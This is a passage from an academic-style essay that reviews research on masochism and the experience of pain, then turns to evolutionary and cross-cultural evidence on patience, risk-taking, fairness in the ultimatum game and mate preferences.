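The Belgian figure is so high partly because the list of activities included blindfolds and ice cubes, and trying one of them once was enough to count. *Fifty shades of Belgian gray* (Holvoet, Huys and colleagues, 2017) also gives the same people's answers to narrower questions. Some interest in BDSM was reported by 26%, while 12.5% did at least one of the activities regularly and 7.6% called themselves practitioners. About 15% had been hit by a partner in a sexual setting, and 6% had been hit with a whip or flogger.

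In Quebec, more people reported masochism online than by telephone, so the Australian telephone figure may be too low. But most people do not finish the online surveys. Holvoet and colleagues invited 8,041 Belgians, of whom 2,764 opened the survey and 1,027 completed it. The invitation mentioned only "a special theme", so an interest in BDSM could not have made people open the survey, but it could have made them stay. The researchers found almost no difference between those who finished and a group who left after answering at least 18 of the questions on BDSM, but this comparison leaves out the roughly 1,600 who left earlier. In Zurich only 13% responded, but they had agreed to a survey about crime, so sexual interests probably had little effect on who took part.

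In Quebec, more women than men reported masochistic desires (27.8% vs. 19.2%), and in the United States, more women than men found pain during sex appealing (14.2% vs. 8.5%). In Belgium, men scored slightly higher on interest in submissive activities. *What Exactly Is an Unusual Sexual Fantasy?* (Joyal, Cossette and Lapierre, 2015) reports that fantasies of submission were common in both sexes.

Most of these questions combine pain with obedience, restraint or humiliation. The American question is the most useful because it concerns pain alone. But someone who finds a bite on the shoulder "somewhat appealing" would say yes to it, and might not want anything more painful. The share of people who want severe pain must be well below 11%, but these surveys do not show how far below.

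### Do masochists feel pain differently?

Kamping, Andoh and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual modulation of pain in masochists*, gave painful laser pulses to people with and without masochistic preferences while they looked at masochistic, neutral, positive or negative pictures. The masochists rated the pain as much less intense and less unpleasant than the comparison group did when the pictures were masochistic, but they felt pain as usual with the other pictures.

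This experiment suggests that masochists dislike stubbing a toe as much as anyone else does. In the masochistic setting, the painful sensation hurt them less than it hurt other people, so they were not enjoying the same amount of pain. De Neef and colleagues suggest that the pictures reduced the pain by bringing back pleasant memories, but excitement of any kind might have had the same effect. To test that fairly, one would have to show the comparison group whatever they found most arousing.

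Defrin and colleagues (2015), in *Attitudes and emotions towards pain and sensitivity to painful stimuli*, found that masochists are less sensitive to pain even outside a masochistic setting. They thought frequent practice was the likely reason, but people who were less sensitive to begin with might also find masochism easier to take up. Wuyts, De Neef and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond pain*, studied how a BDSM session affected the pain thresholds (the point at which growing pressure or heat first hurts) of 34 dominant and 33 submissive partners, compared with people who had no interest in BDSM. Wuyts (2022), in *BDSM*, reports that practitioners had higher thresholds overall, and that a session temporarily raised those of submissive partners further.

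A whipping may therefore hurt a masochist less than an onlooker would think. But a masochist with a high pain threshold could ask for harder strokes, and some evidently want strong pain. In Defrin and colleagues' study, people who reported more intense pain during sessions also tended to report more pleasure. The correlation was 0.41, so pain intensity accounted for about a sixth of the variance in pleasure.

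The evidence on whether masochists enjoy everyday pain is mixed. Defrin and colleagues found that masochists had as many negative emotions about it as other people did, but also got more pleasure from it, according to a later study, *Gaining the Upper Hand?*. Pollok, Krause and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Effects of Painful and Non-Painful Stimulation on Tactile Processing*, found that masochists rated painful laser pulses as pleasant on average, while a comparison group rated them as unpleasant. The groups were small, and people who think of themselves as masochists may expect to enjoy pain and rate it accordingly. Still, these findings make it hard to be sure that masochists enjoy pain only in a masochistic setting.

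People with no masochistic interests can also find pain pleasant if they were expecting worse. In *The importance of context*, Leknes, Berna and colleagues (2013) gave 16 healthy volunteers the same moderate pain in two situations. The volunteers disliked the pain when the alternative was no worse, but rated it as pleasant when the alternative was intense pain. Measurements of their skin and brain activity were consistent with these ratings.

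Relief can also come when pain stops. *Pain for pain*, a study of BDSM among people with chronic pain, suggests that the end of a painful session may temporarily ease the pain they already had. An earlier study, described in *Gaining the Upper Hand?*, found chronic pain in 41.9% of the BDSM practitioners it sampled, compared with around 30% of the general population. The earlier study had no comparison group of its own, and the difference may be due to the proportion of women in its sample.

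### Why someone might ask to be hurt

Many people put up with pain to get something else, as a marathon runner puts up with sore legs. A masochist may likewise accept pain for the sake of arousal, trust or the experience of surrendering control. De Neef and colleagues cite a study of sadomasochistic encounters in online chat rooms, which concluded that their purpose was power and that pain was one of several ways to create it. People in a chat room cannot physically hurt each other, so the study may have missed those who care most about pain. The Belgian survey also fits this explanation, though, since 20–24% had tried restraint or blindfolds but only 6% had tried being whipped.

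Some purposes require real pain. A woman who wants to feel that she can trust her partner to stop needs him to do something she might want stopped. A man who wants to prove how much he can bear needs something hard to bear. Such people could dislike the pain as much as anyone and still refuse an offer to leave it out.

Safety and control may also change what the sensation is like. *Perceived controllability modulates the neural response to pain* (Salomons et al., 2004) found that the brain regions most consistently linked with pain respond differently when people believe they can control it. *Controllability changes pain perception by increasing the precision of expectations* found in an experiment that control also affected how painful people rated heat. Submissive partners usually agree the limits in advance and choose a word that ends the session, so they have more control than it appears.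 But this can explain only part of the pleasure, since dental patients who can stop the drill by raising a hand are also safe and in control, yet do not enjoy the drilling.

Masochism may instead be a by-product of systems that evolved for learning and sexual arousal. *An Evolutionary Psychological Approach Toward BDSM Interest and Behavior* cites an experiment in which vaginal stimulation to the point of orgasm doubled women's pain thresholds. Mild pain may hardly bother people who are strongly aroused, and they may come to associate it with pleasure. Dogs in Ivan Pavlov's laboratory learned a similar association. When they received food after each electric shock, they began to salivate at the shock and stopped struggling against it. Selection could have favoured both the dulling of pain during sex and the ability to learn what goes with sex, without favouring masochism itself.

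Learning of this kind does not easily explain why many masochists remember having the interest so early. De Neef and colleagues cite one sample of men, half of whom had recognised their sadomasochistic interests by the age of 14, and a Finnish sample of mostly gay men, 9.3% of whom said they were aware of theirs before the age of ten. Few of these men could have learned the interest through sex with a partner by then. Their memories seem unlikely to all be wrong, though adults may see their later interests in childhood games that meant little at the time. An explanation based on learning must also account for why most people who are bitten or scratched during sex do not become masochists.

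The body's chemistry may contribute to the pleasure. Wuyts reports that submissive partners' levels of endocannabinoids and the stress hormone cortisol rise during a session. The body makes endocannabinoids, which act on the same receptors as cannabis. De Neef and colleagues compare the effect of pain to the euphoria some people feel after a long run. Dominant partners' endocannabinoids also rose, but the rise was associated with exercising power, not inflicting pain, so it is not specific to pain.

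The philosopher Colin Klein thinks these explanations do not cover every case. In *The Penumbral Theory of Masochistic Pleasure* (2014), he argues that a single sensation can be both painful and pleasant, and pleasant because it is painful. In such cases, the pleasure comes from pushing at the edge of what one can bear. Many people assume this is impossible, because pain feels bad and makes people want to stop it, while pleasure does the opposite. On their view, masochists must enjoy something other than the pain, such as the relief afterwards, and Klein accepts that some do.

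Klein's theory can explain why a masochist might find a light slap boring and a much harder one awful. It also fits the chilli eaters whose favourite cracker was just short of unpleasant, and the riders who like the scariest roller coaster they can stand. It fits painful massage less well, since most people who like it do not want the most painful massage they can stand. They may enjoy it for a different reason, such as feeling looser afterwards. Klein also thinks pain and pleasure very rarely coincide.

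A few people may still simply want pain. Klein's masochist comes close, but he wants pain only near a limit, and probably only a limit he has chosen to test. Someone who wanted pain itself would also welcome moderate pain in ordinary circumstances.

### When is an exception real?

A critic can object that under these explanations nobody could count as an exception. If a man asks for a whipping, someone who holds that everyone dislikes pain can say that he really wants arousal, or trust if he is not aroused, or relief if he is alone. As with suicide and the wish to live, we would learn nothing about people from a claim that no behaviour could contradict.

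We can avoid this by deciding in advance what each explanation predicts in two cases. In the first, a masochist's skin goes numb during a session without either partner knowing, so everything happens as usual except that it does not hurt. In the second, the same person stubs a toe at home, alone and thinking about something else.

| What the person enjoys | Session with numb skin | Stubbed toe |
|---|---|---|
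| Submission or trust | Enjoys it about as much | Dislikes it |
| A sensation that safety and control have changed | Enjoys it much less | Dislikes it |
| Relief | Enjoys it much less | Dislikes the pain but enjoys its fading |
| Arousal linked to pain by learning | Enjoys it less | Dislikes it, though it may cause some arousal |
| Being at the edge of what one can bear | Enjoys it much less | Dislikes it |
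| Pain itself | Enjoys it much less | Enjoys it |

Only masochists who want submission would still enjoy a session if their skin were numb, and only those who want pain itself would enjoy stubbing a toe. A real exception to the shared dislike of pain would be someone who feels injuries as strongly as other people do and likes the feeling even when it brings no arousal, relief or sense of achievement. Such a person would repeatedly turn down a free, harmless painkiller for an ordinary headache.

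If someone likes pain in the way that others like chocolate, the defender should accept that this person is an exception. The defender might reply that this person wants only the pleasure that pain causes, but one could say the same of people who eat chocolate, and they really do like chocolate.

The best candidates so far are the masochists who found laser pulses pleasant in Pollok and colleagues' study and those who got some pleasure from everyday pain in Defrin and colleagues' study. Neither result is enough, since someone can like a brief, safe pulse in a laboratory and still hate toothache, and the masochists in Defrin and colleagues' study also disliked everyday pain. Several of these masochists might have passed the headache test, but neither study included it.

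A few real exceptions would not refute the claim that nearly everyone dislikes pain, but enough people enjoy some pain during sex to refute the claim that nearly everyone dislikes it in every situation. A more careful version is that nearly everyone dislikes pain that they have not chosen and cannot stop. This would be false if, for example, masochists often asked their dentists to leave out the anaesthetic because they enjoyed the pain.

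### The masochist and the Golden Rule

According to the Golden Rule, people should treat others as they would want others to treat them. The masochist is an old counterexample. Suppose Tom likes strong slaps. Taken literally, the rule implies that he should slap other people. It also implies that his wife, who hates being slapped, should never slap him, even when he asks. George Bernard Shaw made the general point in *Maxims for Revolutionists* (1903), advising readers not to treat others as they would want to be treated, because "their tastes may not be the same".

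The usual reply is that Tom has applied the Golden Rule to the wrong thing. In 1963 the philosopher Marcus Singer distinguished the particular things a person wants from the general way that person wants others to behave. Tom wants slaps, but he also wants people to find out what he likes before they touch him. If a colleague who loved cold water pushed him into a lake, Tom would not accept "I'd have enjoyed it" as an excuse. Under the rule, he should therefore ask about other people's tastes, and most people do not want to be slapped.

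The philosopher R. M. Hare gave a similar answer in the same year. On his view, Tom should imagine being in the other person's position with that person's likes and dislikes rather than his own, and ask whether he could then accept the slap.

The case is harder if Tom wants people to ignore his wishes altogether. Even then, it doesn't follow that he should ignore theirs. Anyone who ignores Tom's wishes because he wants them to is treating him as he wishes to be treated. If Tom does the same for others, he has to treat them as they wish, and very few people want their wishes ignored.

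Once the Golden Rule takes account of other people's tastes, it gives less guidance about what to do when wishes conflict. Immanuel Kant complained in 1785 that a criminal could use the rule to argue against his sentence, since the judge would not want to go to prison either. The judge can reply that the rule also requires her to consider the wishes of other people, including the criminal's future victims. This reply seems right, but it doesn't settle how she should weigh one person's wishes against another's.

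The literal version is a useful shortcut when people share a preference. Someone who has trodden on a stranger's foot does not need to ask whether the stranger minded. Where tastes differ, as they do about slaps during sex, people have to ask. Those who practise BDSM generally accept this, and De Neef and colleagues describe safety and consent as core elements of BDSM. So the masochist who hurts others because he likes being hurt seems to exist mainly in philosophers' examples.

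### Unusual interests and mental disorders

Nineteenth-century psychiatrists, beginning with Richard von Krafft-Ebing, classified masochism as an illness. The two main manuals of mental disorders now separate the interest from the disorder, though their criteria differ slightly.

The American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5, uses the term paraphilia for a strong sexual interest outside what it treats as typical, and paraphilic disorder for a paraphilia that causes problems. A masochist has sexual masochism disorder only if the interest has lasted at least six months and causes significant distress or interferes with work, relationships or other important parts of life. Someone who enjoys whippings and is content with it has a paraphilia but not a disorder.

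The World Health Organization's manual, the ICD-11, which came into effect in 2022, no longer lists sadomasochism. Its main test for a disorder is consent. Bártová, Androvičová and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Prevalence of Paraphilic Interests in the Czech Population* that a consensual or solitary practice can count as a disorder only if it causes substantial distress or a direct risk of injury or death. The specialists who proposed the change added that the distress must not come entirely from rejection by others or fear of it.

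Suppose Anna likes her husband to tie her up and worries only that her sister might find out. She has no disorder by the standard these specialists proposed, because her distress comes entirely from fear of rejection. Ben is happy with his sexual life, which includes cutting off his own breath when he is alone. He could have a disorder under the ICD-11, since he could easily die, but he might not under the DSM-5, because his interest doesn't distress him, interfere with his life or put anyone else at risk. The ICD-11 seems to have the better rule for Ben's case.

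Most people with masochistic interests do not seem to suffer because of them. In Zurich, about 18% of respondents had felt such an interest at least rarely in the past year. Only 2.3% had felt it often and suffered at least slightly from it, and slight suffering is much less than either manual requires. De Neef and colleagues cite a survey in which 6% of practitioners said they would rather not have these interests. But practitioners who have joined a club or answered a researcher's advertisement are probably more at ease with their interests than people who keep them secret.

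Some researchers want the DSM to drop consensual masochism too. Holvoet and colleagues note that critics of the diagnosis compare it with homosexuality, which American psychiatrists removed from their list of disorders in 1973. Joyal and colleagues argue that clinicians should judge a fantasy by its effect on the person, not its content. They also point out that submission is too common a theme in sexual fantasies to count as unusual. This is a fair objection to calling it a paraphilia, but the case for treating Anna and Ben differently doesn't depend on how many people share their tastes.

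It is also unclear whether masochism reduces fitness. As Street argues, a liking for broken bones surely would, but masochists seldom break bones. De Neef and colleagues describe a study of 673 people from the general population in which sexually dominant men and sexually submissive women had more biological children than others. The study was about hierarchy between partners, not pain, and birth control has changed how sexual tastes affect family size, so it is weak evidence about human ancestors.

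Even if masochists did leave fewer descendants, that would not make their preference mistaken. Nuns and people who choose not to have children leave none, and this does not show that they want the wrong things. Fitness measures what spread in the past, not what is worth wanting. A preference is better criticised for resting on a false belief (such as Ben's belief that he will always stop in time), leading to something the person regrets, or harming someone who has not agreed to it. These criticisms do not depend on how many people share the preference, and they apply to a taste for sugar as much as to a taste for being whipped.

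## Risk, patience, fairness and mates: how far preferences differ

Few people enjoy pain, but people differ widely in how long they will wait for a reward, how much risk they accept, what they regard as a fair share and whom they want to marry. Selection must have acted on all four preferences, because human ancestors had to store food, hunt dangerous animals, divide meat and find partners, and how well they did so affected how many children they raised.

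### What a mother should save for her daughter

Someone who would rather have £100 today than £105 next year discounts the future. Economists express this as an annual rate, so a person who values £100 today and £110 in a year equally has a discount rate of 10%. Every animal that builds a nest gives up something now for a later benefit. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), the anthropologist Alan Rogers therefore treats patience as a trait that selection has shaped for a very long time, and tries to calculate how patient it should have made people.

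Rogers considers a mother who can eat some food now or save it for her daughter, who will receive it at the age the mother is today. At that age the daughter will have as many childbearing years left as the mother has now, so the same food will do as much for her reproduction. But the daughter has only a 50% chance of carrying any given rare gene her mother has. Selection therefore favours saving only if the food more than doubles in the meantime. If a generation lasts T years, the break-even discount rate i satisfies e^(iT) = 2, so i = ln(2)/T.

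With a generation of 28.9 years, the figure for Taiwan in 1906, the rate is 2.4% a year. In a growing population one would add the growth rate, but Rogers assumes that growth was close to zero for most of prehistory. He expects long-run interest rates to settle near 2.4%, since people with these preferences would borrow when interest was lower and lend when it was higher. He thinks real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates agree with this reasonably well.

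Over shorter delays the benefit usually goes to the person who waits, and her age matters. Rogers considers a woman of 20 who can have a small improvement in her chance of survival either now or at 40. Her discount rate should be about 5.9% a year for the first five years, 5.0% for the next five, 1.2% for the five after that and 0.7% for the last five. At these rates, the later benefit is worth a little over half as much as the immediate one. The rate starts high because she is using up her most fertile years, and it falls once she may have children who could benefit. Rogers predicts that young adults are the least patient people and that children under thirteen are quite patient.

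Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, a comment with the same title as Rogers's paper, accept his general approach but argue that no particular interest rate follows from it, which undermines the 2% figure. A mother of 20 can save food for her newborn daughter to use 20 years later, and a mother of 30 can save food for hers to use 30 years later. To break even, the first mother needs the food to double in 20 years (about 3.5% a year), and the second needs it to double in 30 (about 2.3%). At any single interest rate, at least one of them would do better by saving nothing or by saving more. At 3%, for example, the first mother's food would grow to 1.8 times the original amount and the second's to 2.4 times.

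Their other objection is that Rogers treats all children as equally valuable to selection. A daughter who inherits more food is more likely to survive and have children than her sister who inherits less. Once Robson and Szentes allow for this, the best amount to save depends on how much extra food improves survival at each age, which nobody knows for human ancestors. Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, instead conclude that when each individual faces separate risks, selection favours discounting at the population's growth rate plus its death rate. In a population of constant size where 2% of adults die each year, this rate would be about 2% a year. Risks that affect everyone at once raise the rate.

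### How patient people are

Experiments give much higher rates. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual discount rates*, combined the results of many studies and corrected for researchers' tendency to publish the results they expect. They found an average annual rate of 0.33, which makes £100 in a year's time worth about £75 today. If a mother applied that rate over a generation of 29 years, she would give up £1 only if her daughter received almost £4,000, compared with £2 for the mother in Rogers's model.

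The comparison is rough because Rogers's rate concerns survival, while experimenters usually offer money. A person who can borrow at 10% has no reason to turn down a return of 30%, however impatient they are, so the high rates may partly reflect distrust of the experimenter, a shortage of cash or unfamiliarity with such choices. Matousek and colleagues also found that patience depends on what is at stake and how the experimenter describes the choice. People are less patient about health than about money, and more patient about losses, so no single number describes even one person's patience very well.

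People also change their minds as a reward comes closer. A man may plan on Monday to start a diet on Tuesday, then eat cake on Tuesday. Economists measure this with a factor called beta, which reduces the value of anything that is not immediate, on top of ordinary discounting. A beta of 1 means no extra reduction. Cheung, Tymula and Wang, in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, estimate beta at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards, so a treat loses about a quarter of its value if it isn't available now.

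Rogers's model does not produce such reversals, because its discount depends on the person's age when the benefit arrives, and that age is the same whether the person thinks about Tuesday's cake on Monday or on Tuesday. Collins, Baer and Weber, in *Evolutionary Biology in Economics* (2016), describe Peter Sozou's explanation of the reversals. Suppose an animal does not know how dangerous its surroundings are. If it is still alive in ten years, they were probably fairly safe, so it should discount the eleventh year less than the first. An animal that discounts this way will sometimes reverse its choices. Collins and colleagues conclude that evolutionary theory has so far given little guidance on how patient or cautious people should be, which seems right.

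### The Global Preference Survey

The largest comparison of such preferences is the Global Preference Survey. For *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018), Falk, Becker and colleagues had the polling company Gallup put twelve questions to 80,000 people in 76 countries, which contain about 90% of the world's population. Each country's sample was nationally representative. The researchers chose the questions that had best predicted what people did in experiments with real rewards. To measure patience, for instance, interviewers asked people how willing they were in general to wait. They also asked them to choose between a sum today and a larger one in a year, then raised or lowered the larger sum four times according to their answers. The researchers scaled the sums to local incomes.

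The ten countries with the highest average patience are all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world, and the ten with the highest average risk tolerance are all in Africa or the Middle East. But most of the variation in preferences is between people in the same country.

| Preference | Share of variation that lies between countries | Average difference between women and men, in standard deviations |
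|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | Women lower by 0.06 |
| Willingness to take risks | 9.0% | Women lower by 0.17 |
| Returning favours | 12.0% | Women higher by 0.05 |
| Punishing or avenging unfairness | 7.0% | Women lower by 0.13 |
| Altruism | 12.3% | Women higher by 0.10 |

On these figures, two strangers from the same country typically differ in patience about 93% as much as two strangers from anywhere in the world, so knowing a person's nationality hardly helps to guess how patient they are.

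Part of the variation within countries is measurement error, since people give somewhat different answers when asked the same questions twice. Falk and colleagues say the correlation between the two answers is typically 0.5 to 0.6. If it is 0.5, the true share of variation between countries is about twice the measured share, or 27% for patience. They are confident that the true share does not exceed half for any of these preferences. A separate study, *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, puts the share between countries at no more than 20% for discounting.

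The survey found that patience peaks in middle age in the richer countries that belong to the OECD. Elsewhere it declines with age, so young adults, who Rogers predicted would be the least patient, are the most patient. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* concludes that discount rates are probably U-shaped across age, which fits the richer countries but not the others. The survey took place only once, so some of these differences may be between generations rather than ages. In a country that has recently become richer, old people grew up in very different conditions from young people.

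### Risk and the search for a wife

The coin-toss example showed that selection can treat shared and individual risks differently. Collins and colleagues also describe Paul Rubin and Chris Paul's 1979 model, in which a man needs a certain income to attract a wife.

Suppose a man needs ten cattle to marry. A man with eight should accept a fair bet to win or lose two, because he stays unmarried if he refuses and has an even chance of marrying if he accepts. A man with eleven should refuse the same bet, because he already has enough to marry and would have an even chance of falling below ten, while winning would bring him nothing until he could support a second wife. Both men want the same thing, but an observer who looked only at cattle would think the first was reckless and the second timid.

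Fewer women than men would have remained without a partner, and a second husband would not usually have doubled the number of children a woman had. Women therefore had less to gain from this kind of gamble. The theory predicts that men, especially young men with little to lose, will take more risks than women.

The Global Preference Survey supports the direction of this prediction. Women were less willing than men to take risks in 95% of countries, and the difference was statistically significant in most of these. Willingness to take risks also declined with age, both inside and outside the OECD. Women scored lower than men on patience in only 68% of countries. The sex difference in risk-taking is too consistent to be an accident of a few cultures, but it could still come from something most societies share, such as giving women the care of small children.

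The difference is also small. With a gap of 0.17 standard deviations, a randomly chosen man will be more willing to take risks than a randomly chosen woman about 55% of the time, so sex is a poor guide to any one person's attitude to risk.

Twin studies suggest that genes contribute to these individual differences. If identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes. David Cesarini and his colleagues offered Swedish twins real gambles and chances to give money away, and in 2009 they estimated that genetic differences explain about 20% of the variation in both risk-taking and giving. Andrey Anokhin and his colleagues asked American twins whether they would take $7 at once or wait a week for $10. They estimated that genetic differences explained 30% of the variation in the twins' choices at age 12 and 51% at age 14.

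Measurement error lowers such estimates. If the Swedish gambles were about as reliable as the survey questions, genes would explain more than a third of the stable differences in risk-taking. The estimates describe differences within single countries, so they do not explain why Africans accept more risk than Western Europeans.

Tooby and Cosmides expected people to vary least in the traits that mattered most to their ancestors' reproduction. Patience and caution surely mattered a lot, yet people vary in both, partly for genetic reasons. One explanation is that the best level differed from place to place and year to year, so selection never consistently favoured one level. Another is that being different from one's neighbours can be an advantage, as in frequency-dependent selection. Collins and colleagues cite a model by Gilles Saint-Paul in which trade keeps people genetically varied, because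 a bad hunter who makes good arrows can exchange them for meat. Nobody has shown which of these explains the variation in patience or caution.

### Fairness

In the ultimatum game, an experimenter gives one player a sum of money, and that player proposes how to split it with a second player. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares. If not, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a first player who expected this would offer almost nothing. University students in many countries usually offer 40% to 50%, and they often refuse offers below 20%.

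Selection could have favoured refusing low offers if people bargained with the same neighbours all their lives, because someone known to accept low offers would keep getting them. On this view, students who refuse a stranger's low offer are acting on feelings that evolved when people met few strangers.

Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, explains a more surprising way for selection to favour concern with what others get. Two people fish in the same lake, and the more one fishes, the less the other catches for the same effort. Each person's fitness is (10 − half the other's effort) × own effort − own effort squared. If both care only about their own fitness, each puts in an effort of 4 and has a fitness of 16. Suppose instead that one of them is spiteful and counts half of the other's fitness as a loss. The spiteful person raises their effort to 4.52. The other knows about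 the spite, expects the lake to be emptier and cuts back to 3.87. The spiteful person's fitness is then 16.02 and the other's is 14.98.

Changing the minus sign before "half the other's effort" to a plus sign replaces the lake with a task where each person's work helps the other, such as driving game into a net. In this task, a person who counts half of the other's fitness as a gain does better than a purely selfish one.

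| Who meets | Fitness when effort hinders the other | Fitness when effort helps the other |
|---|---|---|
| Two selfish people | 16 each | 44.44 each |
| A selfish person and one of the other type | 14.98 selfish, 16.02 spiteful | 47.56 selfish, 44.47 altruistic |
| Two of the other type | 14.81 each | 48 each |

When altruists are rare, they nearly always meet selfish people and get 44.47, slightly more than the 44.44 that selfish people get from one another. When altruists are common, they get 48 and a selfish person gets 47.56. Altruism therefore spreads to everyone. Spite spreads only until about 13% of people are spiteful, because two spiteful people do badly together. These results require people to recognise one another's preferences, and they would change if a third type entered the population. But they suggest that how people get their food affects which preferences selection favours.

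In 2005, Joseph Henrich and his colleagues published a study of the ultimatum game and similar experiments in fifteen small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and small farmers. People in none of these societies behaved as if they cared only about money. The average offer ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Machiguenga players almost never refused an offer, even one of 15%. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players refused offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation.

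People offered more where making a living required cooperation outside the family and where they bought and sold more in markets. These two features explained a substantial part of the difference in offers between societies. Machiguenga families largely produce their own food, while a whaling crew in Lamalera needs many people to catch a whale and has detailed rules for dividing it. Individuals' age, sex and wealth did not consistently predict their offers. The table would lead one to expect roughly this pattern, but custom is a more likely cause than genes, since neighbouring peoples with similar ancestry can play very differently.

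The samples were small, and different anthropologists ran the experiments differently, so some of the variation may come from how they explained the game. Henrich and others later repeated the work with a common procedure and again found larger offers where people relied more on markets. Genes may also matter within a society. In a 2007 study of Swedish twins, Björn Wallace and his colleagues attributed more than 40% of the variation in which offers people refused to genetic differences.

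People everywhere may therefore share a readiness to care how others divide things, but they learn from those around them what a fair division is, so strangers may not be offended by the same offers.

### Who takes part in the studies

Before the study of fifteen societies, ultimatum games had produced similar results in many countries, but nearly all the players were university students. In 2010, Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that psychology in general relied on too narrow a range of people. They called the usual participants WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. By a count they cited, 96% of the participants in leading psychology journals came from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12% of the world's population. They also showed that such participants are often unusual. Some peoples, for example, barely experience an optical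 illusion in which two equal lines seem to differ in length.

The objection shows only that a result from students in Michigan is weak evidence about everyone else, not that preferences differ. It is strong for fairness, because wider sampling changed the result, but weaker for discounting. *The globalizability of temporal discounting* tested for the same inconsistencies in many countries, such as a special pull towards immediate rewards, and reports that they are not peculiar to Western samples. Differences between countries accounted for only 2% to 8% of the variation in these inconsistencies. However, the decline of patience with age outside the OECD shows that a pattern found in every rich country may be absent from most of the world.

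Even the Global Preference Survey sampled national populations, so it provides little evidence about foragers, whose lives most closely resemble those in which most human preferences evolved. A question about sums of money in a year's time may mean little to someone who seldom uses money.

### Mates

A woman has to go through pregnancy to have a child, while a man can father one with little time or effort. Evolutionary psychologists therefore predict that women will care more than men about a partner's ability to provide, and that men will care more than women about signs of fertility, such as youth and looks. They also predict that men will value chastity more than women do, because a man can be mistaken about whether a child is his.

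The psychologist David Buss tested these predictions in 1989 with questionnaires from 10,047 people in 37 samples from 33 countries. Women rated a partner's financial prospects as more important than men did in 36 of the samples. Men rated looks as more important than women did in all 37, though in three the difference was not statistically reliable. In every sample men preferred a younger wife and women an older husband. The prediction that men value chastity more than women do held in only 23 samples, with no reliable difference in the other 14. Views on chastity varied far more between countries than between the sexes. Chinese men and women both considered it very important, while Swedes of both sexes thought it hardly mattered.

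Men and women also agreed on most of what they wanted in a mate. Both put love, a dependable character and emotional maturity near the top, above looks or money. In a further analysis of these samples, Buss and his colleagues found that sex explained on average about 2% of the variation in ratings, and country about 14%.

Alice Eagly and Wendy Wood proposed in 1999 that the sex differences come from social roles. If women cannot earn much, they have good reason to look for a husband who can. When they reanalysed Buss's data, several of the differences were smaller in countries where men and women were more equal. Kathryn Walter and her colleagues tested this in 2020 with new data from 14,399 people in 45 countries. Men still gave more weight to looks and youth, and women to financial prospects and having an older partner. Equality did not reliably predict how much the sexes differed over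 looks or money, but couples were closer in age in more equal countries.

The replication strengthens the case that these average differences are very widespread and weakens the explanation based on equality. It does not rule out an effect of social roles, because no country has reached full equality. Both studies also sampled too many students and city dwellers to represent whole countries.

The answers may not describe whom people actually choose. At speed-dating events that Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel studied in 2008, men and women gave the usual answers beforehand. But when they met, looks affected men's and women's interest about equally, and so did earning prospects. What people had said they wanted did not predict whom they liked.

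### Wanting the same thing

If two men both want to marry Maria, their preferences are as similar as preferences can be, but at least one of them will be disappointed. Immanuel Kant made the same point with a story about King Francis I of France, who supposedly said that he wanted what his rival, the emperor Charles V, wanted, namely Milan.

People can have the same kind of preference and still want different outcomes. When two people each want to eat the last loaf, only one can get what they want, whereas two parents who want their daughter to recover want the same outcome. The evolutionary argument mostly explains preferences like the one for the loaf, because selection favoured people who wanted food, safety and mates for themselves and their families. The more alike these preferences are, the more people compete for the same scarce things.

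Some shared preferences cannot be satisfied for everyone even when nothing is scarce. Collins and colleagues discuss a model by Luis Rayo and Gary Becker in which happiness, like a measuring instrument, has a limited range and so reflects how a person is doing relative to others. If everyone wants to be better off than their neighbours, doubling all incomes leaves their relative positions unchanged. But differences in preference can help people get along. A patient person can lend to an impatient one at a rate that suits both, and someone who likes the crust can share a loaf with someone who likes the middle.

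Even close relatives have competing interests, as Robert Trivers showed in 1974. A mother and baby may both want the baby to thrive but disagree about when to wean it. Suppose another month of milk would raise the baby's expected number of children by 0.10, but would delay the next baby and lower its expected number by 0.15. The mother is equally related to both, so selection on mothers favours weaning now. The baby is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling, so for the baby the sibling's loss counts half as much, 0.075, and selection on babies favours demanding more milk. Selection on both would favour weaning only if the sibling's loss exceeded 0.20, or 0.40 if the sibling had a different father.

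David Haig has applied the same reasoning to pregnancy. The placenta releases hormones that make the mother's body respond less to insulin, which leaves more sugar in her blood for the foetus, and her body responds by making more insulin. In mice, even the genes a pup inherits from its mother and father conflict. Only the father's copy of the growth gene Igf2 is active in the foetus, while only the mother's copy is active for Igf2r, whose protein removes the growth factor. Pups without a working paternal copy of Igf2 are born at about 60% of the normal weight. Haig argues that a female's later litters may have another father, so genes from the present father lose less when her pups take more from her.

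These conflicts can arise without preferences, since a placenta has none. They show that selection does not produce harmony even between individuals who depend on each other completely, so there is little reason to expect it among strangers with similar tastes.

The table below sets out how widely people share each of these preferences, apart from whether sharing them brings people into conflict.

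| Preference | Evolutionary prediction | How widely shared | Main source of variation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having rewards sooner | Discounting of a few per cent a year, highest in young adults | Very common, but rates differ greatly and are usually much higher than predicted | Differences between people in the same country | High that people discount, low on the rate and the age pattern |
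| Avoiding risk | Men take more risks than women, and the young more than the old | The average sex difference holds in 95% of countries, with great overlap | Differences between people in the same country, partly genetic | High for the sex difference, low for its cause |
| Fair division | People share, and refuse unfair offers at a cost to themselves | Some concern for others' shares in every society studied, with average offers from 26% to 58% | Local customs of work and trade | High that people are not purely selfish, moderate on what explains the differences |
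| A kind and dependable partner | Both sexes want a partner who will help to raise children | Near the top for both sexes in most countries | Individual taste and country | Fairly high for what people say, lower for whom they choose |
| A partner's looks, youth and money | Men stress looks and youth, women money and maturity | The average sex differences appear in nearly all countries | Individual taste, and equality between the sexes for the age gap | High for what people say, moderate for the evolutionary explanation |
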